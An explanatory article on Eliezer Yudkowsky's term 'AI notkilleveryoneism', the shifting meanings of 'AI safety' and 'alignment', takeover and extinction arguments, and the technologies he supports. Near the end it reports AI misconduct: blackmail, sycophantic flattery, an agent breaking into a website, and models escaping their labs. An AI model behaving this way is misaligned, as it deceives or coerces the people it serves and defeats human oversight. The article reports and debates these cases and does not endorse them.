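# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AI notkilleveryoneism" and his support for technology other than AGI

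## What does "AI notkilleveryoneism" mean, and why did Yudkowsky want a new name?

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is the name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, gave to the project of building AI that does not kill all humans. He had proposed it by the end of 2022 because he thought the older name, "AI safety", had come to cover unrelated and smaller problems, such as whether a bank's software lends money fairly. Yudkowsky says he supports technology in general, including nuclear energy, but makes an exception for AI far more capable than people. He brought his warning about such AI to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with his colleague Nate Soares.

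### Yudkowsky and the fear of extinction

Yudkowsky is a decision theorist who attended neither high school nor college, according to Time's profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 and the community blog LessWrong in 2009. He has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could kill everyone. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at zero. His opponents also treat him as the person to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* for Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They complain that the AI safety community has no single text to reply to, so they reply to Yudkowsky.

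Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky fears superintelligence, and he fears AGI to the extent that it is powerful enough to act like a superintelligence or build one.

The fear starts from two ideas that Yudkowsky treats as settled in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022). Orthogonality is the idea that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not care about people. Instrumental convergence is the idea that most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so machines with very different goals would tend to seek both. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher then on a year's leave to work at OpenAI, retold the usual illustration in *My AI Safety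 Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022). An AI is put in charge of a paperclip factory and told to make as many paperclips as possible, and without any malice it invents a technology that turns the whole solar system into paperclips.

*AGI Ruin* adds that the main source of danger, in Yudkowsky's view, is the lack of a second chance. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill them. They therefore have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

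### From "safety" to "alignment" to the new word

People who worried about extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was later a founding research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, recounts the history in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. He thinks they chose the name to make an odd-sounding subject respectable by widening it to include problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the institute, described his field as AI safety but did not use the label "AI existential safety" for himself. Others had popularized that longer label to counter the dilution that had seemed useful a few years earlier.

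"AI alignment" came into use at about the same time with a narrower meaning, the technical problem of getting an AI's goals to match those of the people who build it. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger reported that "alignment" had become the more popular term and the one more specific to extinction risk.

The word "alignment" took on a looser meaning as language models became products. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a short list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue the pattern. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger describes how alignment techniques made the model usable by anyone, and how a problem that most AI researchers had dismissed became central to their field almost overnight. Researchers began to use "alignment"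 for getting a model to do what people want, whereas it had meant getting the model to *want* to do it. These differ because a model may fail at a task simply because it does not know how. The press picked up the looser sense. In January 2022, Kahn (2022) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, that the term referred to the difficulty of making an AI system do what humans want.

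Some people in Yudkowsky's circle objected to this. The post *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* argued that a model that fails to follow a simple instruction lacks capability rather than alignment, and that toxic or biased answers are not misalignment either. Its author suspected OpenAI of "Alignment-washing", as companies do when they claim green credentials they have not earned, though he called the suspicion speculative.

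"AI notkilleveryoneism" was the next step. Ben Landau-Taylor, a critic of the movement, gives the same order of names in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*: "safety", then "alignment", then Yudkowsky's coinage, which was meant as a name that outsiders could not co-opt. On that reading the ugliness of the word is useful, because no marketing department would want it. (It also put off many of the people it was meant for.)

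Other people's reactions are the best guide to when the term was coined, and they put it no later than December 2022 and probably not long before. On 7 October 2022 Soares said that "alignment" was losing its meaning and that he might soon need a new word, which suggests that no replacement had yet caught on at MIRI. By December, just after the release of ChatGPT, at least one writer who followed these debates was using "AI notkilleveryoneism" in passing, without explanation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, called it a "recent amusing proposal" in a comment under the post about OpenAI's plan. That post answered *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which was online by 7 December 2022. On 21 March 2023 MIRI (2023) published a post on its site about a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The author included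 the old word in brackets because they still expected readers to need it.

### The complaint in his own words

In March 2024, Yudkowsky told the news site Semafor that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks' AIs "make fair loans" are separate projects and need separate names (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). He thought stretching a definition was usually a mistake, since separate problems tend to call for separate thinking, and "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks."

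He also said that most people in the field of AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were trying to broaden any word used for anti-extinction work "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". He gave no evidence for this guess. Krueger's history is evidence against it as an explanation of how the broadening began, since the first people to stretch "AI safety" were the ones who feared extinction, and they did it to win allies.

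Yudkowsky's example in the Semafor article is lending. He does not make the slightly different complaint that people often credit to him, that companies had turned "safety" into brand safety, which means keeping a product from saying things that would embarrass its maker. The article's remarks about content moderation come from other people. An unnamed attendee at a meeting of a White House advisory committee worried that the wider definition mixed political matters such as content moderation with unpolitical ones such as bioweapons. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, mocked the idea that one name could cover both preventing the end of civilization and putting more women in headscarves into generated pictures of mechanics. One commenter attributed a harsher remark to Yudkowsky, that "AI safety" now meant fashionable, fundable topics close to the academic left.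 The remark is second-hand, and another commenter replied that people usually call those topics AI ethics.

The brand-safety version has serious defenders. Chatbots and image generators of the early 2020s came with filters, and Aaronson said in his lecture that OpenAI's were meant to block hate speech, bad medical advice, advocacy of violence, pornography, and pictures of the Prophet Mohammed. Some people who worried about extinction argued at the time that the filters mainly protected companies from liability, and that calling them "safety" taught the public to hear the word as a euphemism for censorship. They also objected that a filter hides bad outputs without making the model less able to produce them, so a company can appear to have made progress on alignment when it has made none. Others answered that few people assume a model is harmless because it has a filter, and that a model which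 could send violent threats on request needs some barrier.

Outsiders found the vocabulary hard to follow. Aaronson told his audience that "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" sound like synonyms to a newcomer, and that he was surprised to learn that the ethics and alignment communities "despise each other". *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) opens with the same story.

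### How low the bar is

Yudkowsky means "not killing everyone" almost literally. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that had less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Elsewhere in the same passage he sets an even lower standard, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He is not asking for mathematical proof that an AI is safe, an AI with exactly human values, or certainty that it will not kill everyone.

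No other engineering field would tolerate such odds, and Yudkowsky does not present them as good. He believes that current methods will almost certainly lead to the death of literally everyone, and that almost all of the difficulty is in getting away from that near-certainty. He thinks a team that managed it could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort.

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, Soares, writing as So8res (2022), compares a barely safe AGI to a probabilistic circuit, which gives the right answer only some of the time. If a circuit is right 51 percent of the time and its runs are independent, taking the majority answer from 10,000 runs reduces the error rate to about 2 percent. Nobody can run a dangerous AGI 10,000 times and go with the majority, a point that *AGI Ruin* makes most strongly. The comparison still conveys Soares's hunch that engineers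 who understood their system well enough to reach even odds would understand it well enough to do much better. A reader can accept the low bar for safety without sharing that hunch.

Only an AGI strong enough for what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act can meet the standard in *AGI Ruin*. A pivotal act is a single large task that prevents anybody else from building an AI that kills everyone. His stock example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he says he does not actually advocate this and uses it to indicate how much power the task would take. An AI too weak to hurt anyone does not count. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe too, but building one does nothing to stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His standard is therefore very lenient about casualties but very demanding about capability. The name expresses only the leniency,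 so it is easy to misread as including any chatbot that has never killed anyone, even one that does not meet the standard in *AGI Ruin*.

### Soares's different quarrel with "safety"

Soares also disliked the word "safety", though for largely different reasons. His October 2022 post adopts Yudkowsky's threshold but objects that "safety" names one part of the task as though it were the whole. He writes that people hear it as a promise never to take risks, or as a contest that a harmless and useless AGI would win. He adds that people who talk of safety often endorse the "precautionary principle", the rule that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows it is safe, or "other such nonsense". Soares rejects the principle because it would forbid risks even where the benefits clearly outweigh them. His own goal is to use AI to bring about an excellent long-term future without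 killing everyone along the way, and he thinks it is critically important that humanity eventually build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky thought the word "safety" had become too broad, while Soares thought it had always been too timid. The new name addresses only Yudkowsky's complaint. "Notkilleveryoneism" identifies an outcome to avoid but not what the AI is for, so it has the fault Soares found in "safety" even more than "safety" does. Soares's remark about the precautionary principle is imprecise, since he names nobody who holds it. In the same post he endorses researchers doing less work on making AI more capable, but he supports that as a way to gain time to deal with one specific danger, which is compatible with rejecting a general rule against risk.

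One commenter under the post thought the whole approach was mistaken. The commenter saw safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring and careful deployment, and argued that it should not be reduced to whether a single system destroys the world. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that these layers help only if someone survives the first failure.

### Was "safety" taken over?

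Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, denies that anyone broadened the term. She told Albergotti that academic researchers first defined the problem of safe algorithmic systems, that trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work, and that this work "always included a broad definition of safety". By her account, the people who want a narrow definition came later. When the British government announced its AI Safety Institute in the autumn of 2023, it tried to limit the term to technical problems with future advanced systems. The US Vice President's speech that same weekend included fraud against the elderly, young people's mental health and the surveillance of workers.

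Nelson's policy examples are accurate, but they date from 2023, after Yudkowsky had given up on the word, so they cannot show what it meant earlier. Albergotti contradicts her about the earlier period. He writes that for most of the preceding decade a small group used "AI safety" for catastrophic risks, and that people who studied bias or surveillance regarded themselves as working in separate fields. Krueger's account falls between the two. He describes the term as broad from about 2015, as Nelson does, but says it was broad because it covered problems like car crashes. Although some people filed fairness under "short-term safety", he calls the safety and fairness fields almost entirely separate. Nelson's argument about what the word *ought* to cover is stronger. She wrote in Science that unchecked technologies serve power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy, and that making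 advanced AI safe includes reducing those risks. Someone who agrees with her could still want a separate name for the risk of extinction.

Christiano's reply is more damaging, because he shares much of Yudkowsky's worry. He writes about "alignment" rather than "safety", and says the term never meant only that AI doesn't kill everyone. He first met it in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase "value alignment", which meant matching an AI's goals to human values. An early MIRI paper called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano used to say "AI control", and switched to "alignment" in 2017 because MIRI and Rob Bensinger, who worked there, suggested it. All these meanings are broader than survival. Yudkowsky's own was the broadest, covering all research relevant to building advanced AIs that produce good outcomes in the real world. Christiano calls this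 "an absolutely terrible definition", because nearly everyone who works on AI believes their work leads to good outcomes and so could claim the label. He has some sympathy for the new name as a label for the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone, but very little for Yudkowsky's complaints that the meanings of words have changed.

The OpenAI post's author conceded that "alignment" had probably never referred exclusively to existential risk, and fell back on the smaller claim that some of what OpenAI called alignment was really capability. Christiano partly agreed and offered a usable distinction that doesn't depend on existential risk. Teaching a model to understand instructions better improves its capability, he wrote, while training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment.

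Christiano has the better argument about "alignment". Even Krueger, who says that researchers invented the word for the hard technical core of extinction risk, admits that they soon used it for their community, their motive and any technical work that seemed relevant. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* finds that even people worried about AI risk still disagree about whether the word means that an AI does what its owner intends or that its goals are good. Because the group had not agreed on a meaning, it had little basis for objecting when OpenAI used the word differently. Yudkowsky has a stronger case about "safety", although his allies were the first to broaden that word too.

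This history doesn't affect Yudkowsky's simplest point, that a bank's unfair loans and the death of everyone are different problems and are easier to think about under different names. People can accept this without fearing extinction. Albergotti, who regards current AI as just automation, compares the situation to asking the US workplace safety agency to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which does fear extinction, said that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes". *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Bensinger as content with "AGI existential safety" until somebody finds a better term, so a sober alternative was already available.

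The drawback of a shared name has since become easier to see. Albergotti warned in 2024 that lumping the problems together would expose work on catastrophes to political fights over diversity. Krueger says something close to that has happened, with the Trump administration and technology interests using the association of "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction alike. He says the association was easier to make because racial and gender bias really were major targets of early safety work on language models. He is unsure how well the tactic has worked, but it led some people to start saying "AI security" instead.

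## Did the name catch on, and does it describe the worry accurately?

"AI notkilleveryoneism" never became the name of the field. Landau-Taylor wrote in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* (January 2025) that it "failed to catch on among those it was intended to describe", and that members of the movement no longer agreed on any name for themselves. He thinks the movement is badly mistaken, so he is not an ideal source on its history, but its own members' writing supports his account. One LessWrong user asked people to stop saying "doomer" and went through the possible replacements without mentioning Yudkowsky's word. Another writer, who worries about extinction and calls himself a doomer, defended "notkilleveryoneism" in a forum argument but said he doesn't use it himself.

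### Where the word survives

The word is still used mainly by people who already know what it means, often as a joke. The post on MIRI's site in March 2023 used it seriously. That spring Yudkowsky wrote in Time that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop dangerous AI projects, and a sympathetic blogger complained that the article had revived all the standard "Bad AI NotKillEveryoneism takes". A social media account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes made most of the jokes in a public collection, which its compilers filed under "AI safety memes". One forum commenter wanted to rename the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, as some pronounceable version of "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum", but the site kept its name.

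Outsiders sometimes meet the same humour in plainer words. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports on a Berkeley training camp for people who make online videos about the danger. That phrase is unclear on its own, so the editors explained it in the second half of the headline, where they called the subject "AI safety".

### An inaccurate word or a rude one

Most people used "doomer" because there was no agreed name. According to Landau-Taylor, the movement's opponents coined the term, many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive, and some have adopted it for lack of a better one. He uses it himself, with an apology.

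The LessWrong post against the word "doomer" argued that it turns a belief, which new evidence can change, into membership of a tribe. Its author also found the meaning unclear. He had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80 percent, but a few people he asked at a party gave him different definitions. Others replied that staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and at neighbouring offices in Berkeley used the word without malice. The post suggested "AI pessimist" instead, but by any normal standard that term also describes Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry who are savagely critical of the people who fear extinction.

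One commenter under the post, a critic of the movement, said people had told him that "AI safety" now belonged to a different group with a different political program, and that "doomer" was rude. Forced to choose, he preferred to be rude. He thought the movement, not its critics, should find a better name, and he promised to use one as soon as the members agreed on it.

His complaint is fair, but it depends on "AI safety" being inaccurate, which another commenter doubted, asking "Wait, who?" about the different group. The complaint is also dated. Krueger writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that usage has "come full circle", so that "AI safety" is once again shorthand for preventing extinction, although it also covers other things. He recalls a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five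 years earlier.

"Doomer" has become a term of attack in American politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who blamed the inflammatory rhetoric of "doomers" after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The word is loose enough to cover a lobbyist, a professor and an arsonist, and people worried about AI have never settled on a name of their own that would make it easy to distinguish between them.

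### Why an awkward name is safe and also useless

In Landau-Taylor's account, other groups took over "AI safety" because the people who feared extinction had the most sophisticated arguments and the most eminent supporters, and using the name brought some of that authority. If he is right, an ugly name like "AI notkilleveryoneism" is harder to take over, because it carries no prestige and is too blunt to apply to unfair loans without sounding absurd.

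Both features make the word hard to use in public. A legislator wants a bill title that colleagues can defend to their voters, and usually wants votes from people with other worries about AI too. A foundation has to print its program's name in an annual report. A journalist has to explain an unfamiliar word before getting to the news. People who fear extinction avoid the word for the same reasons. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced in its newsletter that Illinois had passed America's strongest "AI safety bill", and it calls its report on AI companies the "AI Safety Index".

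Silliness alone can't explain why "AI notkilleveryoneism" failed to catch on. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum urged people to give up cute names, a commenter replied that "junk bonds" and startup "unicorns" had done very well. Those names are shorter, though, and easier to use in a business meeting.

In a discussion of what to call the field, a different commenter doubted that any word could do what Yudkowsky wanted. He thought a word for catastrophe becomes mainstream only when the idea does, and that people then weaken its meaning. He expected even "catastrophic risk" to end up describing accidents that kill dozens of people. The history of "AI safety" and "alignment" fits his view well, and suggests that "notkilleveryoneism" has kept its meaning largely because so few people use it.

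### Would everyone die?

A more serious objection is that the name may overstate the danger. One commenter on the Effective Altruism side fears that AI systems will seize control of the world, and thinks there is a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die. But he puts the chance that everyone would die, given such a takeover, below 50 percent. He argues that an AI might care about people very slightly, just as humans probably wouldn't exterminate every alien they met. Keeping some people alive would take almost none of a very powerful AI's resources, and it might also gain from trading with other powerful beings who wanted humans to survive.

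The commenter compared the name to "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". Someone working on that would have to admit, if asked, that they did not expect Vladimir Putin to kill every American, and that they really feared a terrible war and a bad ruler's lasting power. He suspected that people say "kill literally everyone" because it makes a better story. He also felt that Yudkowsky and Soares had at times been somewhat disingenuous, since both would concede under pressure that survivors were plausible. Yudkowsky replied that he sometimes mentions the possibility of humans being "stored and sold to aliens a billion years later", and that this covers the uncertainty well enough. Soares was somewhat persuaded that leaving the possibility out could mislead people.

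The writer he was answering distinguished the name of a problem from a forecast about it. He said someone can reasonably describe their work as notkilleveryoneism and also argue that an AI takeover is more than 90 percent likely, but that it is a mistake to combine the two and imply that everyone's death is more than 90 percent likely. He also edited his post to refer to the *possibility* of AI killing all humans. The objector replied that the name misleads by default when used by someone who doesn't expect that outcome. The writer then accepted that he should consider whether his estimate for extinction was much lower than his estimate for takeover. The objector called this reasonable and apologised for singling him out.

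The writer's distinction defends the name in general, because people who work to prevent something need not predict it. It also shows that the name suits Yudkowsky better than it suits many of his allies, since he predicts in *AGI Ruin* that current methods will lead to the death of literally everyone. For someone who mainly fears a takeover, the name leaves out most of the worry. An AI that ruled forever and kept a few thousand people in captivity would meet the name's stated goal, but presumably nobody in the movement, including Yudkowsky, would call that a success.

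The difference between extinction and disempowerment also affects how people read survey results. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because the question combines the two outcomes, the answers don't show how many of them expected everyone to die.

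### What the rival names cover

The main alternatives differ in which bad outcomes they include. The table gives their ordinary meanings, with "AI security" in the British government's sense.

| Name | An AI kills everyone | An AI takes over, but people survive | Criminals or states use AI to do harm | A bank's AI lends unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notkilleveryoneism | Yes | No, if taken literally | Only if nobody survives | No |
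| AI extinction risk | Yes | No | Only if nobody survives | No |
| AI existential safety | Yes | Usually | Only if humanity never recovers | No |
| AI security | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | No |
| AI safety | Yes | Yes | Often | In the broad sense |

"Extinction risk" means the same as Yudkowsky's word but is a phrase a minister could use, and it faces the same objection about survivors. "AI existential safety" is better on that point, though Krueger sometimes explains it as preventing extinction specifically. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes the term from the safety of existing products, arguing that the AI of the time was too limited to threaten humanity. It warns that a safety technique that works on current systems but fails on stronger ones could create false confidence. It also looks beyond technical problems, saying that who governs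 powerful AI, and how ethically, could eventually decide whether humanity survives. Because "AI existential safety" is long, people shorten it to "AI safety", which brings back the confusion it was meant to prevent.

"AI security" is the only one of these names that a government has adopted in place of "AI safety". On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the change matched what the public expected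 of such a body, and that his department handled bias through other programs.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But Fortune (2025) said Kyle's remarks echoed recent calls to be less risk-averse about AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and experts described a pivot from safety towards national security. If the work did stay the same, the new name was mostly a message to outsiders about growth as well as danger.

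The British change gave Yudkowsky half of what he had asked for, since it removed bias from the work of an institute concerned with catastrophe. But it separated security from everything else, which grouped fraud with biological weapons. The press release did not mention AI escaping human control. Kyle did raise it in his letter and in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). There he cited a warning by scientists that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

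Yudkowsky's scenario fits awkwardly under the word "security", which normally means protection against deliberate attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of *unintended* harm, including threats to humanity's existence. His scenario fits that definition because nobody in it wants the AI to kill people, and the harm comes from the AI itself rather than an outside attacker.

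### "AI safety" in 2026

Yudkowsky gave up on the term "AI safety", but other people still connect it with him. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the whole AI safety tradition to him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that many definitions put catastrophe first, even some that sound broad at first. The paper criticizes this and argues that the field should have no sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other risks, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's view that different problems need different names.

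In 2026, people commonly use "AI safety" for a broad range of concerns, with extinction roughly central among them. The AI Safety Newsletter (2026) has covered models that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic, cyber-attacks on infrastructure, and the American midterm elections, and nobody seems to find the mixture odd.

People still disagree about whether extinction belongs in the mixture, as a quarrel that autumn showed. On 20 September Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker kept calling people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip machine, but said he was attacking an idea and not a person. The critics of "doomer" on LessWrong had predicted this sort of misunderstanding, since the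 word describes both the idea and the people who hold it.

In October Alexander used "AI safety" in his title for the worry that Pinker had dismissed. Pinker published a much longer essay on 23 November, and in its subtitle he promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a forecast that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI releases biological weapons and then hunts down the survivors with drones. Alexander sees preventing this as the purpose of AI safety, while Pinker classes it as AI doom.

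In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) makes a similar division. After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare website, he argued that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a "machine god" is making it worse. Yudkowsky wanted two names so that extinction would not get lost among smaller problems, whereas Pinker and Korman use two names to keep the smaller problems from being confused with extinction, and they give the respectable name to the smaller problems.

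## Which technologies does Yudkowsky support, and why is superintelligent AI the exception?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" on *Are you anti-technology?*, a page of the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and name four technologies that they publicly champion. These are nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them), human intelligence augmentation, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. They admit that some of these positions are unpopular with the readers they expect. They call superintelligent AI "a very unusual case".

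### The record before the book

Yudkowsky held views like these long before his book. When he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted to bring about superintelligent AI sooner, and he began to worry about it only later. In a short 2007 essay, he defended transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and improve their abilities. He argued that transhumanism is ordinary humanism without the exceptions, so if saving a child's life is good, saving a life is good at any age. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson argued online about how fast an AI could improve itself. The postscript to their collected debate includes a piece on cryonics by each of them, Hanson's "We Agree: Get Froze" and Yudkowsky's "You Only Live Twice".

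Yudkowsky gave the fullest statement of his politics in about 2016, when the science journalist John Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world, in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He wanted to make hiring someone as easy as it was in 1900, remove obstacles to building houses, replace income taxes with taxes on land and consumption, and cut copyright to 28 years. He hoped the resulting boom would earn his government enough goodwill to deal with AI. For AI, he imagined a closed research project on an island, with pay to match the top hedge funds, because he did not see how any reasonable law could delay the technology for long. He also mentioned geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a way to limit the damage from carbon emissions, and said he wanted to live a very long time, though not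 as a cyborg.

Yudkowsky has voiced these opinions, but he has spent his career on AI and human reasoning rather than reactors or vaccine trials, so "champion" overstates his role. The opinions still show that he didn't invent his liking for technology to answer critics of the book.

### The argument from scope

Yudkowsky and Soares treat superintelligent AI as the exception because of "scope". They write that gambling with your own life is different from gambling with your customers' lives, which is different from gambling with the lives of bystanders or of the whole species.

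They are very permissive at the start of this scale. If a "mad invention" endangers only customers who have volunteered and who understand the dangers, they think the decision belongs to those customers. Cryonics and challenge trials are examples. They would also applaud some technologies that hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Their example is London, which burned a lot of coal to industrialize and gave many people lung cancer. They think the world was better off once industrialization was complete. They object only when the risk extends from bystanders to everyone, and "doubly so" when a field is "woefully immature" and the odds are awful.

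The reason for accepting a risk changes along the way. Consent is enough to justify the first two kinds of gamble. Nobody asked Londoners whether they wanted the smoke, so the case for coal has to be that the gains outweighed the harm, and it helps that the survivors could enjoy the gains and eventually clean the air. No such defence is available for a technology that kills everyone. (Plenty of people would reject the defence of coal as well, since those who breathed the most smoke did not always get the most benefit.)

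Suppose, for illustration, that one technology is certain to kill 10,000 bystanders, while a second has a 99 percent chance of killing nobody and a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The second technology's expected death toll, meaning the average over many imaginary repetitions, is 80 million, or 8,000 times that of the first. Its chance of disaster would have to fall to 1 in 800,000 for the two expected tolls to be equal.

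The average also leaves out whether anyone survives to recover. A third technology that was certain to kill exactly 80 million people would have the same expected toll as the second, but it would leave 7.92 billion survivors, who could ban or repair the technology and have children. If the second technology goes wrong, nobody survives to learn from the mistake. Repeating the risk makes extinction more likely. A civilization that faces a hundred such gambles, each with a 1 percent chance of extinction, has about a 63 percent chance of dying out.

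Yudkowsky has applied this reasoning even to the death of most of humanity. When someone on Twitter asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to "form a viable reproductive population", with a sustainable food supply. He later deleted the post because he worried people would take it as a call for a nuclear first strike. A reader can agree that extinction is the worst disaster without thinking it is *that* much worse than the death of nearly everyone.

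### Is AGI really the only exception?

The scope argument applies to any gamble with the whole species, not only to AI. Yudkowsky often brings up an early worry in the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The physicists calculated that it would not, and went ahead. If scope alone decided the matter, any chance above zero would have been too high. In Yudkowsky's view, the difference is that the physicists had a mature theory to calculate with, and AI researchers have nothing like it. So the website's remark about immature fields and bad odds is a necessary part of the argument.

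Engineered pathogens are the most obvious rival to AI as a danger to the world. According to a quip usually credited to Yudkowsky, the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. A commenter on a blog post by the security expert Schneier (2015) objected that resourcefulness matters more than IQ, since he could probably learn how to build a nuclear bomb from the internet but could not get the materials. This objection is weaker for viruses than for nuclear weapons.

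Yudkowsky does not seem to want biologists to press ahead regardless of the risk. In what appears to be his LessWrong comment, he challenged people who thought governments could ban AGI to start with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. He called this a "relatively easy case" that would either teach them something or end their optimism. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* also discusses using such a ban as a rehearsal, though its author vaguely recalls that leading biosecurity experts saw easier ways to make progress. Yudkowsky may want the ban only as practice, rather than for its own sake, but that still would not amount to supporting the research.

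Yudkowsky therefore supports technologies whose failures would leave people alive to deal with them, which is a more accurate summary than "everything except AGI". He considers superintelligence by far the worst exception, but not the only one. He and Soares don't object to all AI, and they suggest that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed up the work on human intelligence.

Others doubt that one exception will be enough. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, treats superintelligence as one case of a "fundamental recurring challenge", in which deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. His other cases include genetic engineering, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces, all of which Yudkowsky has spoken of somewhat favourably. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*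 argues similarly that the growing power of technology has made straightforward techno-optimism outdated. If these arguments are right, the question that Yudkowsky and Soares ask about "this one particular case" will keep arising for other technologies.

### How good is the evidence for the odds?

The 1 percent in the example above is hypothetical. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, and at those odds people can object without a theory of scope. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected death toll would be eight and few people would object. Most of the disagreement is about the actual probability.

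Barnett and colleagues say the book gives no meaningful evidence for its figure. The book's central claim is that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes and also gave them a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues complain that the main chapter on the subject contains a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an imaginary AI company, but effectively no experiments.

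Barnett and colleagues find something closer to evidence in the book's online supplement, which lists six kinds of bad behavior by real AI systems. Examples include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT becoming absurdly flattering after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are very human, and also rare.

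Barnett and colleagues also reject the evolutionary analogy. Natural selection can act on a brain only through the genome, which holds none of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every connection directly. They think this makes training more like an upbringing. If everyone around a child condemns lending money at interest, the child will very likely grow up to condemn it too.

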